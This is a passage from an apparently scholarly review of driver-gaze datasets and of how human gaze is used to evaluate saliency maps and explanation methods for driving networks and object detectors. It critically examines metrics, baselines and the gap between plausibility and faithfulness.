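A second test used the same question to compare laboratory maps with maps from a gaze-prediction network trained on BDD-A. The judges preferred the network's map in 41% of 462 trials. Xia and colleagues call the predictions "nearly indistinguishable" from human maps, but chance would not normally produce a 9-point gap from an even split over that many trials. They also conclude that the network's maps resemble a good driver's gaze more than real drivers' in-car maps do, because 41% is higher than the 29% for in-car maps. That comparison is indirect because no judge saw the two kinds of map side by side.

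### Where drivers look and where they should look

What the reference means depends on the question the judges were asked. DR(eye)VE records where particular drivers looked, including their lapses, while BDD-A is meant to set a standard that a real driver can fall short of.

In practice, it is easy to confuse what drivers do with what they ought to do. *Dynamics of Driver's Gaze* (2018) raises this problem for a system that detects when drivers check their mirrors. The system used signals from the car and a road camera as well as the driver's gaze, so it may have learned when a driver ought to check the mirror instead of whether the driver did.

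A normative reference is more attractive than a descriptive one for judging a driving network. If a driver failed to notice a cyclist, a network that did notice would be marked down when compared with a descriptive map. But a laboratory map may well include the cyclist.

Treating BDD-A as normative assumes that people who imagine being driving instructors look where a driver should. The evidence for this is a vote by 32 other people, and neither the assumption nor the vote connects the maps to safe driving. Kotseruba (2024), in *Investigating and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze*, makes the same objection to laboratory annotations of accident videos, because nobody can guarantee that the looking habits a model learns from them would have prevented the crash. She also notes that drivers can take several months to several years after driving school to develop good scanning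 habits. BDD-A required only a year of driving experience, so some participants may still have been developing those habits.

BDD-A therefore records where observers think a driver should look. It comes closer to measuring plausibility than DR(eye)VE does, because it relies on observers' judgement both to make the maps and to approve them.

### Human weighted sampling

Even in clips chosen for their braking, most frames are routine. Training lowers a network's average error over all frames, and predicting gaze at the vanishing point is nearly right for most of them. Missing a pedestrian in a few frames barely raises the average. Xia and colleagues observe that models trained on DR(eye)VE tend to become "vanishing point detectors". Their own network, trained on BDD-A, also easily got stuck predicting a small area in the middle of the picture unless they used dropout, which randomly switches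 off parts of the network during training.

Their remedy, human weighted sampling, uses the gaze data to choose which frames the network trains on more often. For each frame they compute D, the KL divergence between the viewers' map for that frame (H in the earlier formula) and the viewers' average map for the whole clip, which replaces M.

Take the invented drive with nine routine frames and one in which a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The average human map over road centre, pedestrian, traffic light and verge is (0.65, 0.15, 0.1, 0.1). For a routine frame, D is about 0.01. For the pedestrian frame it is

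0.2 · ln(0.2/0.65) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.15) ≈ −0.24 + 0.83 = 0.60

so the pedestrian frame stands out without anyone having labelled it. Real maps have far more cells, and their divergences run higher.

Frames with D below 1 get a low fixed weight, so the network still trains on them occasionally. Between 1 and 3, frames get more weight the rarer their value of D is in the dataset, so training covers the range more evenly. Above 3, the weight stays constant to keep the network from memorising a few unusual frames. The network trains on runs of six frames, and the chance of drawing a run depends on the sum of its frames' weights. Xia and colleagues also capped the weights at the start and end of each clip, where the breaks between clips may have distracted the viewers.

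The table shows the results on the test clips. "Unusual frames" are those with D above 2. SALICON is a network for predicting gaze on ordinary pictures, and the researchers retrained it on BDD-A.

| Model | KL, all frames | Correlation, all frames | KL, unusual frames | Correlation, unusual frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed average map | 1.50 | 0.46 | 1.87 | 0.36 |
| SALICON | 1.41 | 0.53 | 1.76 | 0.39 |
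| Network trained on DR(eye)VE | 1.95 | 0.50 | 2.63 | 0.35 |
| BDD-A network, equal sampling | 1.24 | 0.58 | 1.71 | 0.41 |
| BDD-A network, weighted sampling | 1.24 | 0.59 | 1.67 | 0.44 |

Weighted sampling slightly improved predictions on the unusual frames and did not worsen them on the rest. The network trained on DR(eye)VE had a worse KL divergence than a map that never changes, but it had not been trained on these clips because the researchers' attempts to retrain it failed.

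They also checked whether the weighted network attended to the same pedestrians as the viewers. Viewers had looked at 33% of all the pedestrians in the test clips and at 48% of those the network attended to. That is better than choosing at random, but a fixed central map might also do better, since viewers are probably more likely to look at pedestrians near the middle of the road view.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos doubt that such weighting can make up for weak data. When they retrained several networks on BDD-A, the network by Xia and colleagues had a KL divergence of 1.84, against 1.04 for both ViNet and the video-only version of SCOUT, which use no weighting. This is a poor test of the weighting, because they report that the code for the frame weights is not available, and Xia and colleagues' network relies on AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Their experiment with SCOUT on DR(eye)VE is better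 evidence, because only the weighting changed, and it helped a little.

A more basic limit is that D measures how unusual the gaze is, which is only loosely related to danger. When the car in front brakes hard, viewers keep looking at the middle of the picture, so the frame counts as routine. If a pedestrian is crossing for most of a clip, the average gaze map already includes the pedestrian, so those frames get little extra weight.

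Scores on BDD-A have risen only slightly since 2018. In the comparison that *DiffAttn* published in 2026, four networks tie for the best correlation, 0.64. Gaze maps from about four viewers are noisy, which may limit how well any network can score.

### Giving way in front of a screen

Laboratory viewers can't steer or brake, and they see only what the camera recorded. Measuring how much this matters requires laboratory gaze and in-car gaze for the same videos. In *MAAD*, Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues (2021) collected 24.5 hours of laboratory gaze on DR(eye)VE videos, which already had in-car gaze. The videos showed mostly town driving in daylight, and the viewers were 23 licensed drivers who used a chin rest to keep their heads still. They watched for risks, as a safety driver supervising an automated car would. For about 30% of the recordings, the researchers made the task harder or different,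 for example by blurring the video, turning it upside down, or asking viewers to read text on the screen.

Gopinath and colleagues built MAAD to study attended awareness, their term for the parts of a scene that a person has attended to recently and probably still knows about. Annotators watched about 54,000 short recordings marked with a viewer's gaze, then rated from 1 to 5 whether that viewer was aware of a given spot. These ratings are outsiders' guesses from gaze, so they cannot show when a viewer looked at something but failed to take it in. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are imperfect and that watching videos is not a perfect substitute for driving.

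Kotseruba and Tsotsos compared the laboratory viewers' gaze with that of the original drivers. The two groups looked in similar places when the car had right of way. When it had to give way, the drivers' gaze peaked at both sides of the picture, towards the side windows and mirrors, while the viewers' gaze stayed nearer the centre. At one three-way junction, the driver repeatedly checked the side road, but the viewers mostly watched the middle of the picture or passing vehicles. Lane changes showed a similar difference.

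Some of this follows from the equipment, because viewers in a laboratory can't look out of a side window that isn't on the screen. They also had little reason to check the visible part of the side road, since it was so small.

The narrow picture may affect laboratory gaze more than the viewers' lack of control over the car. In *CoCAtt*, Wijayaratne, Shen and colleagues (2021) consider laboratory gaze less credible because the viewers aren't the drivers. But in their own simulator, which had a 130-degree view, eleven people checked the rear mirror more often when supervising an automated car than when driving. If people without control scan more widely when there is more to see, a wider screen might remove much of their tendency to look at the centre of the picture at junctions.

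BDD-A has the same narrow view. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also found blur, reflections, obstructions or compression faults in nearly 37% of its clips. The camera was tilted, off-centre or partly blocked in more than 150 clips. The real driver may have had a clear view of a hazard that the laboratory viewers could barely make out.

Braking takes up 47% of frames, compared with 12% in DR(eye)VE, because the clips were chosen for their braking. Turns and lane changes make up about 7% of frames in both datasets. Many clips end just before a junction or halfway through a turn, and the dataset has only 15 cases of giving way at a junction without lights, compared with 105 in DR(eye)VE.

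These gaps can make a network look better than it is. At junctions without lights, the KL divergence of video-only SCOUT on DR(eye)VE is nearly three times as high when the driver gives way as when the driver has right of way. On BDD-A it rises only from 1.01 to 1.25. The BDD-A result is uncertain because it rests on so few cases, but Kotseruba and Tsotsos plausibly suggest that the laboratory viewers probably didn't check the side roads, which made their gaze easier to predict. A network that never attends to crossing traffic could then score well even at junctions where it should attend to that traffic.

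### From the laboratory back to the car

To answer the criticism that laboratory gaze is unrealistic, Xia and colleagues trained their BDD-A network further on the 200 DR(eye)VE clips with laboratory gaze, then tested it against the real drivers' gaze maps. It did about as well as the network that Palazzi and colleagues had trained on in-car gaze, with a KL divergence of 1.72 against 1.76 and a correlation of 0.51 against 0.54. The network needed the extra training because BDD-A has no motorway driving, where the view blurs and drivers look farther ahead.

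The network had never trained on in-car gaze, so laboratory and in-car gaze clearly have a lot in common. But the test averages over all of DR(eye)VE, where most frames show a car keeping its speed and lane, and laboratory viewers and drivers agree on those frames. Palazzi and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.51 for a fixed average gaze map on the same dataset. The two evaluations differed in detail, but matching that figure is little evidence that the network had learned how drivers look around. A separate score for frames where the driver gives way would have been a much harder test.

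The network trained on laboratory gaze also highlighted more cars, pedestrians and cyclists than the one trained on in-car gaze. This matched the human gaze recordings, in which laboratory viewers looked at more of these road users than drivers in cars did.

Xia (2019), in *Driver Eye Movements and the Application in Autonomous Driving*, later tested the predicted gaze on a driving task. A network estimated the car's speed from a low-resolution view of the whole frame plus sharp patches where the gaze model expected a driver to look. The patches improved the estimates, most of all in critical situations with pedestrians. This is better evidence that laboratory gaze marks useful places, because the test measured the accuracy of speed estimates rather than similarity to another gaze map.

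## A steering network compared with drivers' gaze

Xia used predicted gaze to choose what a network would see. In *Matching Representations of Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Eye Gaze for Human-Machine Interaction*, Hwu, Skorheim and colleagues (2021) at HRL Laboratories in California instead trained a network on driving alone, with no gaze data. They then used the gaze in DR(eye)VE to check whether the network had come to rely on the places where drivers look. They hoped a car could one day use such a network's heatmaps to show a distracted driver where to look.

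### The network and its heatmaps

They started with VGG16, an image-recognition network from 2014. The part they kept has 14.7 million parameters and turns each frame into 512 grids of 33 by 60 positions, one for each learned pattern. They replaced the output layer with one that averages each grid and predicts steering and speed from the 512 averages. The new layer has 512 weights and one constant for each of the two predictions, or 1,026 parameters in total. DR(eye)VE has no steering angles, so they estimated the car's turning and forward movement from the change between consecutive video frames.

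They made heatmaps by relevance propagation for three versions of the network:

- one with random weights throughout
- one with weights learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and an untrained output layer
- one with the same ImageNet weights and an output layer trained on driving

They added two baselines that know nothing about driving. Spectral residual is a formula that picks out visually unusual regions, and DeepGaze II is a network that predicts where people look in ordinary pictures. After dropping night drives and uneventful frames, they had 56,266 frames to compare. Their main score was cosine similarity, which treats each map as a long list of pixel values:

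cos = (A · B) / (‖A‖ · ‖B‖)

One similarity measure is 1 when two maps have the same pattern and 0 when they don't overlap. Another, Spearman correlation, compares the rank order of the pixels. The printed Spearman values run from about 800 to 1,600, but by the paper's formula they can't exceed 1, so only their order is usable here.

| Heatmap | Median cosine, all frames | Attentive frames | Inattentive frames | Place on the rank measure |
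|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral residual | 0.0062 | 0.0062 | 0.0065 | 2nd |
| Random weights | 0.0091 | 0.0091 | 0.0096 | 3rd |
| ImageNet weights | 0.0111 | 0.0111 | 0.0114 | 5th |
| Trained on driving | 0.0133 | 0.0134 | 0.0130 | 4th |
| DeepGaze II | 0.0133 | 0.0132 | 0.0142 | 1st |

As Hwu and colleagues had predicted, the closer the network's training was to driving, the better its heatmaps matched gaze, measured by cosine similarity. On this measure, the driving version tied with a network built to predict gaze, and it was the only one that matched gaze better when the driver was attentive. Using an object detector, the researchers found that the driving version put more weight on traffic lights and on vehicles in the road than the ImageNet version did. In one motorway frame, subtracting the ImageNet map from the driving map left mainly the lane markings.

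### Why a random network matches gaze

The random network, which had no training, reached 69% of the driving version's score. ImageNet weights added 0.0020, and training on driving added another 0.0022, only about a sixth of the final score. On rank correlation, the random network scored higher than both trained versions. Hwu and colleagues suggest that this measure suits relevance maps badly because the maps consist of diffuse outlines. That could explain why all three versions scored below DeepGaze II, but not why the random network scored above the other two.

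Earlier work on saliency maps gives a likely reason for the random network's score. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether a saliency method reveals anything a network has learned. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting at the output, and checked whether the map changed. In the second, they trained a copy of the network on shuffled labels. The copy memorised over 95% of its training pictures but could only guess on new ones, so its maps should have differed from the original network's.

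Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which drops negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. With some other methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible after much of the network had been randomized. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which marks outlines without using a network, produces pictures very similar to some saliency maps.

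Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain how this can happen with several methods, including a common form of relevance propagation. Each unit in a random layer has weights that point in some random direction, and it responds only if that direction roughly agrees with the picture. Adding up the weights of the units that responded, without the negative contributions, gives something close to the picture itself:

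R(x) ≈ x

Here x is the picture and R(x) is the heatmap, scaled to the same size. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer and many units. Untrained image networks can also pick out objects. *A Random CNN Sees Objects* (2021) found that adding up such a network's internal responses and keeping the above-average positions located objects "surprisingly well".

Hwu and colleagues describe their random network's heatmap as evenly distributed outlines, which fits this account. In a road scene, the sky and the tarmac are fairly plain, while cars, signs and buildings cluster near the horizon, where drivers mostly look. A map of outlines will therefore overlap somewhat with gaze even if it contains no information about driving.

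### A blank map would have scored higher

Another problem with cosine similarity is that a map with no information doesn't score zero. A uniform grey map scores the square root of the share of the picture that the gaze patch covers. Palazzi and colleagues represented each gaze point as a hill with a standard deviation of about 14 pixels, which is equivalent here to a flat patch of about 2,500 pixels, or 0.12% of the frame. A grey map would therefore score about 0.035, or more if the driver looked at several places within the second, while the best heatmap in the table scored 0.0133.

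A concentrated map unrelated to gaze would usually score lower than the blank grey map, because cosine similarity tends to be higher for more even maps when the positions are unrelated. Some of the differences between the three versions may therefore come from how spread out their maps are. Pearson correlation avoids this by subtracting each map's average first. DeepGaze II also scores lower than the blank map, which is odd for a good predictor of gaze. Perhaps the calculation differed from the printed formula, as it must have for the rank measure. If so, the 69% figure may be unreliable too, because it is based on these scores.

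### Attentive and inattentive frames

The difference between attentive and inattentive frames is small, about 3% for the driving version. Hwu and colleagues report that it is statistically significant, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so the 56,266 frames provide far fewer independent observations. On the rank measure, all five heatmaps, including the random network's, matched drivers' gaze better in attentive frames.

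It is also unclear which frames they compared. They write that they kept only frames annotated as attentive, but then report scores for inattentive ones. DR(eye)VE's annotators labelled only the 108,060 frames where gaze was far from its average position. A random fifth of those is about 21,600, so most of the 56,266 frames were probably unlabelled ones where gaze was near that position. Gaze was far from it in every inattentive frame. If so, a fixed central map would also match the attentive frames better than the inattentive ones, probably by much more than 3%.

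### What 1,026 parameters can learn about driving

Training on driving changed only the output layer, so it could adjust the weight given to each of the 512 patterns that VGG16 already detected but could not add new ones. Averaging each grid also removes nearly all information about position, so a traffic light at the edge of the picture counts about as much as one straight ahead.

This makes the emphasis on traffic lights harder to interpret. The network may have learned that cars stop at red lights, or it may have learned that traffic lights are a sign of being in a town, where cars go slowly whatever colour the light is. Either would put a bright patch on the light, where a driver checking its colour would also look. Changing the light from red to green in the picture and seeing whether the predicted speed rises would help to tell the two apart.

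The saliency method may also respond too little to the output layer. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested VGG16 with the same software toolbox that Hwu and colleagues used, and found that several common relevance-propagation rules nearly ignore the later layers. A rule that passes back only positive contributions multiplies together one table of non-negative numbers per layer. The product C of many such tables approaches a form in which

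C · v ≈ (a single number) · c

whatever the relevance v that starts at the output. The pattern c is always the same, and the output layer can only make it brighter or darker. In one picture, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. The plainest rule, which keeps negative contributions, doesn't have this fault. Hwu and colleagues don't name the rule they used. Their maps did change after training, so it can't have ignored the output layer completely, but it may have understated the effect of learning to drive.

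Similar maps can also be correct, though. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, kept the lower layers of VGG16 and randomised the rest. Plain areas such as a lake and grass stayed dark on the relevance maps. If the lower layers don't respond to a region, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. The ImageNet and driving versions share everything except the output layer, so their maps should have a lot in common. Binder and colleagues also warn against ranking saliency methods by the randomisation test alone, because noise passes it easily. Several relevance-propagation rules that do badly on it do better than plain gradients in tests that cover up parts of the picture.

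Hwu and colleagues also don't report the network's prediction error, so readers can't tell how well it drove. They shuffled the frames before putting 80% into the training set, so about 96% of test frames would have had a training frame 1/25 of a second before or after them. With so few trainable parameters, the network probably couldn't memorise much, but the comparison still doesn't show what happens on unfamiliar roads. Palazzi and colleagues avoided this problem by not splitting any drive between the training and test sets.

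### What a fair comparison needs

Hwu and colleagues included a random-weights baseline, which was needed to show how little training added to the match with gaze. Such a baseline should use the same architecture and saliency method as the trained network, and its results should be averaged over several sets of random weights, since one set may match gaze by luck.

The other necessary baseline is a central map, a simple blob in the middle of the image. In Palazzi and colleagues' tests on DR(eye)VE, such a map had a correlation with gaze of 0.40, while three general-purpose methods for finding eye-catching regions scored between 0.04 and 0.11. Beating a general-purpose method like spectral residual is therefore weak evidence that a network attends to the same things as drivers.

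A score also needs a ceiling, because two people watching the same road don't look at exactly the same places. The natural ceiling is how well one person's gaze matches other people's. DR(eye)VE can't provide it, having only one driver for each moment, but researchers have since measured one for accident videos in a laboratory. With all three figures, one can work out how much of the possible improvement a network achieves:

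share = (network − better baseline) / (human − better baseline)

Suppose a network has a correlation of 0.55 with gaze, compared with 0.30 for a random network, 0.51 for a central map and 0.65 for another person. The network covers 29% of the gap between the central map and the other person (0.04/0.14), even though its correlation looks close to human.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, came closer to this standard with Atari games. They made saliency maps of game-playing networks by blurring one small region of the screen at a time, and compared these with a model of expert players' gaze. The correlation was already 0.17 before training and rose to 0.32 afterward. The trained networks' maps also resembled human attention more than they resembled maps of movement or of eye-catching features.

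Agreement with human attention rose with the game score during training (an average correlation of 0.81). Both could have risen simply because the networks were learning, so this doesn't show that attending like a person made them play better. Some differences from human attention were sensible. For example, networks that gave more weight to distant rewards attended to the number of lives left, which human players rarely looked at. The researchers attribute this to people keeping such things in memory.

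Comparing a saliency map with drivers' gaze can't establish that the map is faithful, even with every baseline in place. To establish that, researchers need cases where they know which part of the image determines the correct output. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. The maps, even those from guided backpropagation, highlighted the right object and looked different from a random network's. A driving simulator could provide a similar test by making the car's correct speed depend on only one of two equally conspicuous objects placed side by side.

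### Few later comparisons

Few studies since 2021 have directly compared a driving network with drivers' gaze. Koorathota, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Gaze-Informed Vision Transformers*, trained a 12-layer transformer to predict from a single frame whether a driver would turn left or right. They used 6,006 frames from ten people driving in virtual reality and 728 from DR(eye)VE. The network's attention weights covered more of the scene than drivers' gaze did. In fog, drivers looked at fewer places for longer, while the network's attention weights were spread across the whole frame.

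The overlap with gaze fell after the fifth layer, and a network cut to its first five layers was about as accurate as the full one. The agreement score for such a network therefore depends on which layer's attention weights the researchers choose. Those weights may also have little to do with what determined the network's output.

In the simulator study *AEGIS*, a network that learned by trial and error to follow another car attended mostly to the ground. It finished 18% of its test runs in an unfamiliar town without a collision. A network that first copied human driving attended to the car in front and finished 46% without a collision. Its attention was still more scattered than that of a third network, which was trained with gaze guidance. A model predicted the gaze maps used to judge all three networks, so part of any mismatch may come from that model's errors.

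General-purpose models may be the next to be compared with drivers' gaze. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models that process both pictures and text, without training on gaze, predict where people look when searching a picture for an object. A comparison with drivers would require tests on moving scenes.

A network can drive well and still produce a heatmap that people can't read. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024) examines CIL++, a camera-only network trained to copy recorded driving (imitation learning), and reports that its activation maps were "far from human-readable" even when it drove perfectly. Such a map would score badly against human gaze, and the score alone couldn't show whether the network relied on unusual cues or the map misrepresented what it relied on.

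## Human attention as a yardstick for explanation methods

Hwu and colleagues trusted their saliency maps and used drivers' gaze to judge the network. Two other studies instead used human attention to judge which saliency method explains a network best. One of them measured faithfulness separately, so its results show whether the explanations closest to human attention are also the most accurate.

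### Four explanations of a crash-warning network

In *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents*, Karim, Li and Qin (2020) built a network that estimates from dashcam video, frame by frame, how likely a crash is in the next few seconds. It combines information from the current frame with a running memory of the last few. They trained it on 3,600 five-second clips and tested it on another 900, where it reached an average precision of 94%. A third of the clips in the dataset contain a crash.

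They then used Grad-CAM and three of its variants to make saliency maps for the network's crash score. For comparison, twelve volunteers watched 100 of the test clips on a screen while imagining they were driving. Half of these clips contained a crash, and the viewers didn't know which. The eye tracker recorded about 144 gaze points per frame, twelve from each viewer within a tenth of a second, so each frame's gaze map shows where only twelve people were looking.

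The table gives normalised scanpath saliency (NSS), AUC and KL divergence. The study also computed a second version of AUC, which ranks the methods in nearly the same order.

| Method | NSS, crash | AUC, crash | KL, crash | NSS, no crash | AUC, no crash | KL, no crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.23 | 0.70 | 4.55 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 4.63 |
| XGrad-CAM | 1.23 | 0.70 | 4.55 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 4.63 |
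| Grad-CAM++ | 1.13 | 0.76 | 12.75 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 8.02 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.10 | 0.50 | 13.13 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 13.24 |

Karim and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM and the nearly identical XGrad-CAM explain the network best, but the ranking depends on the score used. Grad-CAM++ has the best AUC on clips with and without a crash, and the best NSS on clips without one. However, its KL divergence on crash clips is almost as bad as that of Eigen-CAM, whose maps rank fixated points no better than chance. The researchers reasonably attribute the high AUC of Grad-CAM++ to the metric's light penalty for stray bright areas.

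They also count Grad-CAM's low scores on the crash-free clips in its favour. They argue that people always look at something, but nothing they look at on a quiet road points to a crash, so a good explanation of the crash score should match their gaze less. This is reasonable too, but it means that a good score is high on half the clips and low on the other half, and the gaze data can't show how low it should be.

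A central blob would have been a useful baseline. The one that Bylinskii and colleagues tested had a higher AUC (0.78) than any of the four methods here, though on different pictures.

### How a misleading explanation could win

Karim and colleagues conclude from Grad-CAM's match with human gaze both that the network focuses on the regions people focus on and that Grad-CAM explains the network well, but each conclusion assumes the other.

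Suppose the network has learned that crashes in its training clips often happen on wet roads, and it raises the alarm when it detects reflections on the road. A faithful map would highlight the reflections. Another method might highlight the car in front regardless of what the network does. Viewers mostly watch the car in front, so the second method would get the better score. A developer who relied on that score would choose the method that does not reveal the fault.

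The study's figures suggest that the network may use such cues. At the setting that catches 80% of crashes, the warning came 4.50 seconds before the crash on average. The clips last five seconds and the crashes start in the last two, so the average warning must come within the first half second. Something in the opening frames must already distinguish crash clips from the others. It could be heavy traffic or something unrelated to danger, such as how the clips were filmed. The example maps in which Grad-CAM closely matches gaze all come from the last two seconds before a crash, long after the typical warning.

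The researchers themselves call the human maps "a reasonable reference" rather than an ideal one, because viewers can miss hazards that the network detects.

### Deletion and insertion tests

In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured plausibility as similarity to human attention maps and measured faithfulness separately, with deletion and insertion tests.

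In the deletion test, a program replaces the brightest 1% of the picture, according to the saliency map, with random colours and records how far the network's confidence falls. It then does the same with the next 1%, and so on. The insertion test starts from a black picture and reveals the brightest parts first. Each score is the area under the resulting curve, which amounts to an average over the steps:

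deletion = average over k of [c(x) − c(x without its brightest k%)]

insertion = average over k of [c(brightest k% of x alone) − c(black picture)]

Here x is the picture and c is the network's confidence. Higher is better for both scores. Many other studies plot the confidence remaining after deletion, where lower is better.

A detector might be 90% sure it has found a car, mainly because of the dark shadow underneath. Removing the shadow lowers its confidence by 0.6, while removing the bodywork or the wheels lowers it by only 0.1 each. If a map ranks the shadow first, then the bodywork and the wheels, removing the parts in that order gives cumulative drops of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, which average to a deletion score of 0.70. A more human-looking map that ranks the bodywork first and the shadow last gives drops of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, and scores 0.37. The map that looks wrong to people scores higher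 because it shows what the detector uses.

These scores need a control, since deleting enough of any picture ruins the prediction. Outside driving research, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM's pixel order with a random one. Deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave an area under the confidence curve of 0.081, against 0.211 for the random order. Inserting pixels gave 0.888 in Grad-CAM's order and 0.605 in the random order.

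*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes a benchmark that removes the regions a saliency map marks as brightest, then retrains the network on the altered pictures so that they are less unfamiliar to it. Several saliency methods did about as badly on this benchmark as a random ranking.

### Searching for vehicles

Liu and colleagues tested image classifiers, which name the main object in a photograph, and object detectors, which draw boxes around objects. They used two classifiers and 144 photographs of things such as lions, pizzas and umbrellas. They trained two detectors, Yolo-v5s and Faster R-CNN, on 69,400 street pictures from BDD100K, the collection that also supplied the videos for BDD-A. Each detector found about 76% of the labelled objects in new pictures.

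For the human attention maps, the researchers picked two sets of 160 street pictures. Forty-nine people searched the first set for cars, trucks and buses, and 27 searched the second. Participants pressed a key when they thought they had found every vehicle, then clicked on a blank screen where the vehicles had been. For the photographs, the researchers took gaze data from an earlier study in which people either named the object or explained, as if to a young child, why its name was right.

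For the classifiers, human attention maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM maps, so people and classifiers apparently relied on different features. Gaze from the explaining task was more faithful than gaze from the naming task. The researchers suggest that people naming an object look at just enough to be sure, while people explaining it look at everything relevant.

The detectors gave the opposite result. On the insertion test, the human maps were in most cases more faithful than those from the saliency methods, even though the participants knew nothing about how the detectors worked. The methods included FullGrad-CAM and FullGrad-CAM++, which the team had just developed and which, unlike Grad-CAM, keep track of where in the image the gradient was strong.

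The deletion results were less clear. For Yolo, the human maps had the better final score, but a shorter paper by the same team, *Human Attention-Guided Explainable AI for Object Detection* (2023), notes that FullGrad-CAM did better when only a small part of the picture was deleted. That method had evidently found some key features that the human maps ranked lower. For Faster R-CNN, the two new methods seemed to beat the human maps. Liu and colleagues discount this because the saliency maps for that detector are fragmented, which can distort deletion scores. But fragmented maps probably also distort insertion scores, in the opposite direction. Scattered specks show too little of a car for a detector to recognise it, while a smooth human map reveals a large piece at once.

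Human maps may suit detectors better than classifiers because a detector's confidence in a car has to come largely from the car and its immediate surroundings, and people searching for cars look at cars. A classifier can recognise a lion partly from the dry grass around it, where people have little reason to look. A map that only filled in the detector's own boxes might also have scored well, and comparing it with the human maps would have shown how much the gaze data added.

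### An explanation fitted to human attention

The team then asked whether human attention could improve the explanations. Their method, HAG-XAI (human attention-guided explainable AI), adjusts eight parameters used to compute the saliency map and leaves the network unchanged.

Like Grad-CAM, the recipe combines a layer's responses with their gradients. Four of the numbers set how much weight positive and negative values get:

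φ(v) = a · max(v, 0) + b · min(v, 0)

The gradients have their own a and b, and so do the responses. The other four numbers set the width and strength of two blurs, one for the gradients and one for the finished map. With R for the responses and G for their gradients, the map for one object is

map = blur₂( max(0, Σₖ blur₁(φ(Gₖ)) · φ′(Rₖ)) )

where k runs over the layer's grids, and φ′ is the same function with the responses' own weights. For detectors, the program also scales each object's map by its total before adding the maps together and applying the second blur. A distant car then gets as much weight as a nearby bus, because people searching a scene tend to attend more to small objects. The team chose the eight numbers that best matched the human maps for the first set of street pictures, and tested them on the second.

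For the classifiers, fitting raised plausibility in most cases and slightly lowered faithfulness in most. For the detectors, the maps' correlation with human attention rose to about 0.7, and they were also more faithful than those of the existing methods, except on the deletion test for Faster R-CNN. The team also tested parts of the recipe separately:

| Detector and recipe | Correlation with human attention | Insertion | Deletion |
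|---|---|---|---|
| Yolo, nothing fitted | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.448 |
| Yolo, blurring only | 0.668 | 0.081 | 0.561 |
| Yolo, full recipe | 0.691 | 0.084 | 0.566 |
| Faster R-CNN, nothing fitted | 0.535 | 0.056 | 0.776 |
| Faster R-CNN, blurring only | 0.640 | 0.132 | 0.669 |
| Faster R-CNN, full recipe | 0.720 | 0.129 | 0.670 |

For Yolo, blurring alone accounts for about 95% of the improvement in both faithfulness scores. Its raw maps consist of small specks, and the method mainly learned from 49 people's gaze to blur them. The gaze data set the width of the blur, but tuning the width directly on the insertion score might have worked as well without eye tracking. For Faster R-CNN, the method's other steps made the maps resemble human attention more closely without making them more faithful.

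Liu and colleagues also tested the parameters fitted for Yolo on 5,000 everyday images from another dataset. HAG-XAI again scored best, but only slightly ahead of ordinary Grad-CAM, with 0.756 against 0.741 on deletion and 0.133 against 0.109 on insertion.

The journal version, *Human attention guided explainable artificial intelligence for computer vision models* (2024), also measures user trust. Fitting raised trust for both kinds of network, even though the classifiers' explanations had become less faithful. Choosing explanations by how human they look can therefore lead users to trust less faithful explanations more.

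### How closely plausibility follows faithfulness

The two properties can rise together on average without being closely related, so Liu and colleagues also compared them image by image. For the FullGrad-CAM methods, the correlation between plausibility and the insertion score was 0.09 for Faster R-CNN and 0.18 for Yolo. For the deletion score, the correlations were −0.04 and −0.03, neither significantly different from zero.

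The researchers take the insertion result as a sign that people and detectors may attend in similar ways. But a correlation of 0.18 means that plausibility accounts for about 3% of the variation in faithfulness, and 0.09 means less than 1%. How closely a single saliency map matches human attention therefore indicates almost nothing about its faithfulness.

Karim and colleagues used gaze to rank whole methods rather than single maps, and the evidence for this use is mixed. Of the 160 street pictures in the first set, 122 show a vehicle partly hidden behind something else. On these, FullGrad-CAM++ matched human attention better than Grad-CAM++ for both detectors. Its insertion score was also higher for Faster R-CNN (0.060 against 0.014) but lower for Yolo (0.011 against 0.025), so for Yolo, choosing by gaze would have selected the method that did worse on this test.

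The match also depends on the network layer and the human viewers' task. *Demystify Deep-learning AI for Object Detection using Human Attention Data* (2024) found that Yolo's early layers were more similar to the attention of people passively viewing a picture, and its later, feature-combining layers to that of people searching for objects.

### From detectors to driving networks

The favourable result for detectors may not carry over to driving networks. The detectors find vehicles in still pictures, and the human maps come from people doing the same task. A driving network's choice of speed might depend on a brake light, a bend in the road or a shadow, and no bounding box marks the region it should use. In that respect it is more like an image classifier, for which human attention was a poor guide to how faithful an explanation was.

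*Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) studies driving networks but uses people's ratings instead of gaze. The researchers trained three networks to decide from two video frames whether the car could accelerate, steer left or steer right. To test faithfulness, they covered the regions that each explanation marked as important and measured how much the network's decisions changed. Five licensed drivers separately rated how convincing the heatmaps were on a scale from 1 to 5.

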